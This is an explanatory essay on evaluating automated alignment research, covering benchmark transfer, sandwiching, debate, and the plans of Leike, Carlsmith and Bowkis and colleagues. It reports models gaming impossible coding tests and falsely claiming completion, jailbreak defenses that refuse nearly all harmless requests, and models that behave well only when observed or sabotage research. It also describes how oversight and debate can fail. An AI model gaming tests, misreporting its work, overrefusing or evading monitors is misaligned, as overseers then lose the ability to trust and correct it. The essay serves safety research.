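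The check on general ability could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The earlier claim that the agents' methods didn't make the models less capable is therefore too strong, and the revised paper says that the methods "largely" preserved capability.

### Does a good score carry over?

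Both research teams had to ask whether a high score carried over to other tests. Chen and colleagues measured this by giving some agents only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on a second and lost 12% on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks each improved on their own benchmark, but none of the winning methods improved the average result on the benchmarks its team hadn't seen.

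Some jailbreak defenses scored high by making the model refuse almost everything. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected such methods, but a team that hadn't anticipated it would have reported excellent results.

Using several benchmarks helped, up to a point. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking. The audit scores behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

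| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came as benchmark scores rose from the bottom to the middle of the range. Further increases brought little or none. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: the benchmarks may provide no more useful information, the small models may already be about as safe as they can become, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect with so few methods. They hadn't run the experiments that could distinguish between these explanations.

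All of this evidence concerns transfer from one scored problem to another. To test whether success carries over to questions with no answer key, someone would have to give open-ended problems to agents with different scores and get trustworthy judgments of their work. If the agents with higher scores also did better on the open-ended problems, scores would be some guide to how well an agent does open-ended research.

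The closest evidence so far isn't encouraging, though it doesn't show whether agents that improve on scored problems will also improve on open ones. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used, and experts rejected both of its papers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluates agents on long AI research tasks, concludes that they sometimes reach competitive solutions, but not consistently, and that genuine innovation is rare.

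Chen and colleagues say their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They add that benchmarks are only proxies for how a deployed model behaves, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers who train an agent on an easily scored task to improve it at another can measure the improvement only by judging its work on the second task. If people can't judge that work reliably, the researchers need either a good theory of how skills carry over or a better way of judging.

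Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision will itself provide the better way. If people can train a strong model well with a weak teacher, they could be the weak teacher for a fuzzy task, and the model might learn to judge research better than they can. Anthropic suggests trying this on the ability to scope research projects. But no one can compute a PGR for that task. In the worked example, the 90 comes from a strong model trained on correct answers, and nobody has a set of correct answers about which research projects are worth doing. Researchers would have to trust that a method that recovered most of the gap on chat preferences would also do so on research scoping.

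### Non-experts marked by experts

Researchers can also create a gap in expertise by giving a task to people who can't judge it well. They offer these people some kind of help, then use experts' verdicts to see how much it improved the non-experts' judgement. This design is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

Suppose non-experts are right 55% of the time when they judge whether medical advice is sound, and 76% of the time when an AI critic helps them. If doctors are right 90% of the time, the critic has closed 21 of the 35 percentage points between the non-experts and the doctors. That is a PGR of 60%, calculated for people instead of models.

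*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to software. A user who knows too little about programming to specify exactly what she wants or check the result works with a language model to produce a document. An expert who took no part then rates how well the document matches what the user intended. The debate experiment with stories created a knowledge gap more easily, by not letting the judges read them.

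Help doesn't always close the gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who had extra assistance did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, and experts found much of the AI-written guidance in the second study unhelpful. The studies are better evidence that useful help is hard to design than that it is impossible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress on such methods in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production.

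The design depends on the experts being right. If it had been run in 1880, with physicists as the experts and members of the public as the non-experts, the physicists would have said that the luminiferous aether exists. Help that persuaded the public to believe in it would have counted as a success, and a layperson who doubted it for good reasons would have been marked wrong.

It also assumes that non-experts struggle with expert questions for the same reasons that experts struggle with open ones. A patient who misjudges medical advice usually lacks facts that a doctor could supply. The judges of the deception paper already have the facts, so a method that works by supplying facts would help the patient much more.

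Better evidence would come from cases where the experts of the time were wrong and the error is now known. Researchers could give judges only what was available before the correction and see whether AI help led them to the right answer sooner. Kempe's flawed proof of the four-color theorem would make a good test, except that any AI critic would have learned from its training data that the proof is flawed. An experiment that uses experts' current opinion as its answer key can't produce such evidence, because any answer that differs from that opinion counts as an error.

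### Finished research as a hidden key

Researchers could avoid the problem with Kempe's proof by using a recent reversal that the AI system hasn't read about. More generally, they can give a system a question from a study published after its training data ended and use the published result as the key. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this for testing methods on fuzzy tasks, since a finished project contains many hard judgements whose outcomes are now known. *Into the Unknown* points out that most benchmarks for research agents have this kind of key, which exists because a person has already done the work.

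The results so far are modest. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of the outcomes of 405 experiments from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that on tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, agents matched the published result in only a minority of cases. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the leading models of 2025, without special training, did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas.

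A published result is also a less certain key than a teacher's answer sheet, partly because it may be wrong. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. A system that predicted a significant effect for every study would score 97% if graded against the original papers and 36% if graded against the repeats. One that always predicted no significant effect would score 3% and 64%. Training a system on the original papers would teach it to repeat their errors.

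Chance affects even a correct result. *TasteVal* (2026) asks models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. It reran 24 of them nine times each with different random starting points, and the scores varied so much that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would have made noticeable errors. Scoring predictions against a single published result therefore penalises some good ones.

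The key also records only the route somebody took. An agent that finds a different but valid answer may lose marks for it, and questions that people gave up on seldom get into the literature. A system trained on finished research would see few of the dead ends it would meet in open research. Wen and colleagues think agents could help fill this gap, because their logs keep every failed attempt.

*ARE-bench* (2026) has 75 tasks from researchers' own projects, and the agent starts with the project's files as they were, including outdated versions and failed attempts. It uses a checklist of 1,173 yes-or-no items in place of a single result, though somebody had to decide what belonged on the checklist. According to the paper, an evaluation that ignores the project's earlier decisions can overestimate how well agents do.

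To show that skill on finished research carries over to open questions, researchers could have a system make predictions about unanswered questions and wait for the answers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* takes a small step in that direction by testing a model on unpublished projects, which it couldn't have read about. But benchmark scores could still show which ideas were better. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case without such a check. Someone might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and learn little about honesty.

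### The judgements on either side of a crisp score

Researchers had to make fuzzy judgements before the agents in these experiments could start. Chen and colleagues chose which ten failures to study, and accepted a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to check that it brought out the intended behaviour. They also decided that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and that a fix for one needn't work for the other.

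That decision determines what the 82% for deception means. The winning method trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not the user applied pressure, for example by offering a tip for a false answer, and to correct false statements planted in the conversation. This would matter to a developer whose chatbot gives in to its users. It has much less to do with strategic deception like a poker player's, and a reader who sees only "deception" and "82%" may assume the score covers both.

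The judges also had to foresee how a score could improve for bad reasons. In longer runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues used the audit to score ten kinds of behaviour at once. They added checks for models that produced gibberish, which the audit would rate as harmless, for models that realised they were being tested, and for models that refused too many requests or got worse at one thing while improving at another. They could only add checks for problems they thought of, and they point out that there is no benchmark to improve on for a failure nobody has noticed yet.

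The same holds for interpreting the result. The first release of the paper claimed that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, and that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, and the revised text says that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. The agents' main results hadn't changed, but the researchers had changed their description of what those results showed, and no score could determine which description was right.

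In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The result scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the agent was also optimising for that audit, the scores aren't independent evidence that it nearly matched the company's own alignment work. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't apply to alignment overall.

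Wen and colleagues expect the hard part of alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting them. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing the methods would have. This supports Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than doing it, at least while the methods remain understandable. Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results.

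People still invent the measures. Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in 2023, and the agents of 2026 only had to raise it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every later study that optimised for that measure, and reviewers could miss it because the scores would still be improving.

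## What do plans for automated alignment research assume about evaluation?

AI agents can already raise an alignment score that people have defined. Several researchers want to hand most of alignment research over to AI, including the parts that nobody knows how to score. Any such plan needs a way to tell good research from bad, and the plans differ most in what they use to do this.

### Leike's plan of 2022

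Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* described OpenAI's strategy. People would build an automated alignment researcher that could make progress faster than they could, and then spend their own time judging its output instead of solving the alignment problem for all future systems themselves.

This goal relaxes many requirements. The system doesn't have to be fully aligned, because people would mistrust everything it produced and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate. It wouldn't need an internet connection, a long memory or goals of its own, and it could be expensive to run because it wouldn't compete for customers. But this approach works only if people can judge the system's research, so the plan depends heavily on evaluation being easier than generation.

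Leike didn't expect people to manage this unaided. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* pointed out that AI progress lets systems do harder tasks without making people able to reliably judge harder ones. He therefore wanted to use scalable oversight, meaning any method meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. He favoured recursive reward modelling, in which people rate an AI assistant's help with judging a piece of work and train the assistant on those ratings. If the help is also too hard to rate, they train a second assistant to help with the rating, which is an easier job, and so on until they reach something they can judge themselves. Leike thought the method only had to work well enough to supervise alignment research.

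Early results encouraged him. In one experiment, model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, although the task wasn't hard for people to begin with. His team also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well its critiques revealed the difference. A large gap would have meant that the model could detect flaws it left out of its critiques. The gap was small, but he was worried that it didn't shrink as models grew.

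Leike also answered an objection about claims that are easy to get right but hard to check. A computer can quickly establish with a statistical test that a very large number is almost certainly prime, but a debater who wants to refute a false claim that a number is prime has to find a divisor, which can take far longer. Leike replied that judges could learn how the test works and accept its result as evidence. A harder case is an AI system that has a reliable hunch that the number is prime but can't give any evidence. Leike would throw away any code that relied on the hunch, even though the code might work. Developers would lose some good work, and people would have to do the uncheckable tasks themselves, but he thought alignment research could tolerate this. His rule removes work that looks unsupported but, like Christiano's advice to ask for another try, it doesn't catch work that looks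 sound and is wrong.

### Leike's position in 2026

By January 2026 Leike was leading alignment science at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the work of reading records of model behaviour. It had been able to pass the team's brainstorming interview for researchers since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fairly simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

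He didn't know why the team had made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had reliable labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason couldn't improve the results. If he is right, the failure is better evidence about the test tasks than about research, but the team still lacks a test task that resembles research.

Besides the marking schemes, he suggested that developers could get around the problem by collecting training examples of good research taste. They could also let agents try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and have agents replicate the most interesting ones. Even if none of this worked, he expected large gains, because decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research.

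But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much depends on it. Leike wrote in 2022 that choosing the right problems offers enormous leverage, and that it was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to AI systems that might not be aligned. Somebody also has to do the filtering, and conference reviewers were much better at discarding weak papers than at picking the best of the strong ones. Replication would remove lucky results, but it wouldn't reveal that a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

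In April 2026, when Anthropic published its study of agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. The team had chosen weak-to-strong supervision because it hoped progress there would let people supervise fuzzier work.

Jacob Pfau, who wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* with Bowkis and others, sent Leike three objections to the January post:

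- Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Copies of one model, or a few closely related models, would make the same mistakes.
- Fuzzy judgements run through all of research. An agent that writes code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can afford to check every such choice.
- Judgement will get worse as models pass human ability, because fewer human examples will exist to anchor it and more will depend on people's preferences.

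Leike agreed that shared mistakes were a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice recurring errors and instruct the models to avoid them. On the second point, he thought most of the small judgements don't matter much, though he called fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. On the third, he said developers can collect examples directly from alignment researchers, because a human-level automated researcher doesn't need to go far beyond human ability. He would leave the problem of scaling far beyond that level to the automated researcher.

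His first reply covers only the errors that reviewers notice. Researchers could test the second by having agents remake the small choices in a finished project in other reasonable ways and counting how often the conclusion changes.

Pfau had another worry about the third. An agent that produces many papers' worth of research in a week will develop its own sense of what is worth pursuing, much as senior scientists have hunches they can't explain. Developers would then have to either let the agent direct the research by a taste that nobody understands or give up much of the speed.

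### Judging the work and judging the worker

Leike's most general argument for his plan was that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, human researchers couldn't convince one another either. Carlsmith objects that researchers who read a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that she was trying to do good research, and they rely on it. They may have much less such evidence about an AI system that developers trained to win approval. People could therefore judge one another's research well enough but not an AI system's.

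He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by studying its claims, or by looking into the authors' reputation and the review process. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts he could invent so much. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

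Carlsmith wants developers to build what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), which is AI labour that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might still supervise it. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could instead build the MVP and use its help with the rest.

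He has the same tools in mind as Leike for output-focused evaluation, but he isn't sure how much they can do. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online gig workers could judge new research in string theory, even with the task split into small pieces and AI systems debating each one for them. Physicists might likewise be unable to judge superhuman string theory. But the goal is only to judge work at the level of top human experts, which he expects to be substantially easier.

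Process-focused evaluation means finding out how a system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. They can also try to look inside the model. If reliable tools showed that it was trying its hardest to produce good research, people would have some reason to trust work they couldn't assess directly.

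In 2022 Leike wanted to avoid relying on a model's skills carrying over to tasks that nobody evaluates. He called this "flying blind", since people wouldn't know when the skills had stopped carrying over. Carlsmith would study where skills carry over, which is better than assuming that they do. But the test at level 2 is informative about level 3 only if difficulty is the main thing that changes. The standard for a right answer also changes between a scored alignment problem and a question such as "Does this benchmark measure deception?"

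### Empirical research first, conceptual research second

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research and worries most about evaluating conceptual research. He proposes automating the empirical research first, then using an enormous amount of it to improve how people judge conceptual research. He argues that this order isn't circular, for the same reason that a developer doesn't need to do a lot of physics to build a system that can do physics.

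He suggests several experiments that automated researchers could run:

- Keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see which kinds of AI help let those people find them.
- Build a simulated society, have AI systems forecast what will happen in it, and run it forward to check.

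These are versions of the experiments with hidden answers described earlier. They share the same limitation: because somebody knows the planted mistake, they can show only that a judge has learned to find mistakes people can plant. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy or forecasting, but notes that analytic philosophers agree fairly well about which objections are strong, even when they disagree about the big questions.

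He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. Deciding whether to trust it would still be partly conceptual, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

Companies also have strong reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems, since they want AI systems that can do biology or devise business strategies. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but cautions that a company can usually recover from a bad judgement in those fields. He adds that developers may automate AI research long before biology, in which case better evaluation methods could arrive too late to help with alignment.

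A commenter on his essay objected that ordinary empirical science already depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. A scientist who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same results, and conclude that biology is messy. The commenter thought that one of the experiments hadn't measured reabsorption. The shorter time appears to be how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, which may differ from how long the cells take to reabsorb it. Somebody has to think of that explanation, because repeating the experiments would not suggest it.

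Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but experiments could test it. Someone who proposes the explanation about the gap between the cells can also test it.

The commenter answered that this works only for ideas that somebody has proposed. A reader can usually check a missing idea that an AI system names, but not its claim that nothing is missing, as with the dormitory list and bugs in code. The commenter had seen language models overlook such confusions. Carlsmith thought this problem was no worse for alignment than for other fields, since a company that asks its AI system for a better model design also can't tell what the system failed to suggest.

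The two largely agreed by the end that an AI system that is bad at conceptual work will be bad at normal science too, so companies will have a commercial reason to improve its conceptual work. This helps Carlsmith's plan, but it also means that the first stage needs some of the judgement he hoped that stage would help to produce. Missing an idea is also worse in alignment, because a company that overlooks a flaw in the evidence for safety may deploy a dangerous model, whereas overlooking a model design leaves it with a slower one.

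### Errors that nobody intends

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could end in disaster even if every agent honestly does its best. They imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents, each of which works with people to align its successor. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of how likely the successor is to be safe. They define "safe" as not pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's opinion. If it is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess the one after it. The assessment therefore also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

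Automated alignment research could fail because an agent sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a way to align the next system and everybody knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and focus on a third, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving the developer confident in a system that isn't safe.

Human research contains undetected errors too, but they give five reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to spot:

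- Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that survive are mostly those that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. An agent might store a test for hidden objectives in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
- Agents share training data and often the same weights, so many of them may make the same error.
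- Agents produce research in large volumes, which hurries reviewers and makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another.
- The arguments for the safety of a superintelligence may be ones that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of training models to win approval in a 2024 experiment on misleading answers, and Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat one another far more than human reviewers do. The file name is a weaker example, because a reviewer who has heard of the problem can search for it in seconds. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be easy to correct once they are known. The concern about arguments that people can't follow is still speculative, and Leike's plan tries to avoid such arguments by stopping at human-level AI.

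Bowkis and colleagues also cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. This behavior is easy to catch in the tests because the testers know the tasks are impossible. But the results show how models behave when honest work can't earn a good score, and nobody knows in advance which research questions are like that.

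### Ten favourable papers

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is safe, but all depend on the same unproven theory of how language models behave. The theory in their example is the "persona selection model", roughly the view that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to play.

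Suppose a developer has no idea whether a system is safe and puts the chance that it is unsafe at 50%. Ten papers then report tests of it, and all ten results are favourable. A safe system would get a favourable result every time, and an unsafe one would get a favourable result half the time.

Suppose there are 1,024 safe systems and 1,024 unsafe ones, and all the safe systems get ten favourable results. If the papers are independent, half of the unsafe systems fail the first test, half of the rest fail the second, and so on, leaving one after the tenth. Of the 1,025 systems with ten favourable results, one is unsafe, so the risk is about 0.1%.

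Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all ten papers is false, and that the results would then be favourable whether or not the system is safe. About 205 unsafe systems would get ten favourable results because the theory is false, and about one more would get them by luck. Of the 1,230 systems with ten favourable results, about 206 would be unsafe, so the risk is about 17%.

| Favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk if they share an assumption with a 20% chance of being false |
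|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 17% |

A developer who overlooks the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, even though all the results in the ten papers are correct. Ninety more papers of the same kind wouldn't help. To bring the risk below 1%, the developer would have to be about 99% sure of the shared theory, which is a conceptual judgement that experts may disagree about.

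One paper that tests the theory itself would be far more useful. Suppose the test always supports a true theory and supports a false one only 10% of the time. A favourable result would cut the risk from 17% to about 2.5%. Using different methods also helps. If five of the ten papers depended on one theory and five on another, and each theory had an independent 20% chance of being false, the risk would be about 5%.

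Leike relies on several kinds of evidence. When a reader suggested that training might remove the visible symptoms of misalignment and leave the cause, he agreed that he would be sceptical if automated audits were his only evidence. But he also had fixed benchmarks, tools for looking inside models, researchers' own investigations and the experience of millions of users. This variety helps less if the sources could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it might be observed could do well on most of them.

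Some shared weaknesses are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that others can be missed even by comparing every pair of papers. Suppose three papers are each wrong half the time, and for some hidden reason the number of wrong papers is always odd. Any two look independent, yet all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as independent papers would be. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

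An assessment of a large body of research could be based on a few key papers, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could run a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. The new studies would be scored by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read every study the assessment depends on. But if the original studies shared a mistake, the new ones would reproduce it, because the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions.

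A commenter on their paper thought they had exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. The commenter argued that people who know AI systems produce a lot of poor research will discount it, perhaps treating millions of AI-written papers like thousands of human-written ones, and so will change their beliefs little. The commenter expected the main harm to be wasted effort.

Discounting helps, but the right discount depends on how the papers are related. In the example above, a developer who counted the ten papers as about 2.3 independent ones would correctly estimate the risk at 17%. With the same discount, 100 papers would count as 23, and the estimate would fall to about one in 10 million, though the actual risk would still be 17%. A fixed discount therefore fails as the number of papers grows, and automation would increase that number. The commenter's developers would be safe only if they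 capped the total weight they gave to related papers.

Another commenter raised a real case from finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of mortgages with models that estimated how likely the loans were to default together, using data from years in which house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable given its data, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell. Better arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the data that could have exposed the problem lay outside the period everybody had agreed to study.

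### Can people judge the parts and add them up?

Scalable oversight is supposed to make hard judgements manageable by breaking them into parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems can narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller steps of the argument until they reach one that a person can judge. In the mathematical versions, an honest debater can defeat a dishonest one even though the judge settles only a few small questions.

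Bowkis and colleagues doubt that breaking the task into small questions will work for a safety assessment, because some of those questions will still be fuzzy. One might be how much researchers can learn about ordinary models by experimenting on one they deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts disagree about such questions, but the existing methods assume that one person can answer them clearly and correctly. Breaking up the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how far that is true in alignment research.

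They also think the parts are hard to put back together. A debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a deduction, so if every step is true, the conclusion is true. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, ten judges could each examine one paper and correctly report that it is favourable, but a simple combination of their reports would still give 0.1% instead of 17%, because no judge was asked about the shared theory.

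A commenter on Griffin's note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, considered splitting the checking among human specialists, with a great mathematician confirming the mathematics and engineers confirming the design. The commenter wouldn't bet the world on it, and thought somebody has to understand the whole argument. Even then, the people in charge may have to take that person's word, as US Army officers had to accept physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

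The formal results on debate require the few human judgements to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that requirement for the simpler case of one person questioning one model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Anyone using the guarantees has to supply both error rates, and measuring the first requires knowing which claims are false.

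*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can mislead the judge even when the verdict is correct and every report is accurate, because the debaters still choose which other facts the judge hears and how to present them. In a debate about the imagined deception paper, for example, the dispute might narrow to whether the deception rate fell from 30% to 12%. The judge would correctly decide that it did, but might also conclude that the method makes models honest, because neither debater had a reason to mention role-play.

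There is little evidence from experiments. *Confirmation bias* reported in July 2025 that there was no known published test in which human judges did better with such a method than by questioning a modern leading model. Debate had beaten that kind of consultation only when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Pfau also found that nearly all the gain from extra AI critics and rebuttals in one debate experiment came from averaging over several of them. Choosing the strongest critic added very little except in one coding test. As with conference reviewers, averaging wouldn't help with a flaw that all the critics miss.

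### Making the research easier to judge

Some researchers want to change what alignment research produces so that people can judge it more easily. In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others announced a non-profit, *Sequent*, later renamed Resolution. They argue that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that training one will turn out well. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which could fail, and to automate as much of the work as possible. They think theory makes more automation possible because it gives people better ways to decide which results and directions to keep. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant is meant to speed up this work or to produce evidence of why alignment is hard.

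This fits both Leike's and Carlsmith's views. In 2022, Leike's example of a safe and useful AI researcher was a system that proves theorems, because a computer can check the proofs. A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues similarly argued that the paper's criticism applies to engineers who test one system after another, but much less to AI systems that build a theory of alignment from the ground up.

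A theory would also depend on human judgement. When OpenAI released its mathematical results, people still had to check that the formal statements meant what mathematicians thought they meant. A proof that a system is "safe" would need a formal definition of safety and a formal description of a trained model, and people would have to judge whether both matched reality. They could make that judgement once for many results and spend years on it, but a mistake would affect every result.

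Another commenter, who verifies the safety of machines such as vehicles, thought Bowkis and colleagues had counted too many tasks as hard to supervise. Engineers in that field list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep searching for kinds they left out. This turns part of a vague judgement about safety into a number. The commenter conceded that this method doesn't address correlated evidence, and thought the hardest remaining cases were systems that behave differently during tests.

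### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether mistakes will show up while people can still correct them. Leike expects a gradual change from today's models to an automated researcher, so developers can adjust their safeguards with each model. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He thinks the capital required will keep any new model from suddenly gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. Griffin's cruxes include whether models will improve smoothly or in jumps, and whether lessons from current models hold for superhuman ones. Bowkis and colleagues plan for the case in which the first visible mistake is a catastrophe.

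Gradual progress strengthens the optimists' case but doesn't settle it. Small steps between models help if a wrong assumption causes small failures first, but they help much less if the assumption holds for nine models and fails on the tenth, when the model gains a new ability. Researchers can study past models to see how often each pattern has occurred, for example by checking which safety findings from one generation failed in the next and whether anyone had seen a warning.

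They also disagree about how much depends on the judgements that remain fuzzy. Leike thinks these take little of a researcher's time and most of the small ones don't matter. Carlsmith thinks people may need few new conceptual advances to build the first automated researchers, though he expects a safe superintelligence to require more. Bowkis and colleagues consider the final estimate of risk a fuzzy judgement, so automating everything before it could leave developers with far more evidence but no better idea of how much weight to give it.

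People also disagree about what to do with research they can't judge. Leike said in 2022 that it should be thrown away. Carlsmith would also consider what is known about the system that produced it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that knowing how a system's skills carry over could be enough, but they say nobody can yet predict this reliably or check it on the tasks that matter. In the meantime, a developer that follows Leike's rule may have to turn down research that a less careful competitor would use.

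One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that alignment research might be harder to automate than capabilities research, however hard people work at it. The commenter gave much the same reasons as Griffin and concluded that society would need laws or norms to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith basically agreed that this was very possible, and he thinks slowing AI development will be extremely important even if alignment research is successfully automated.
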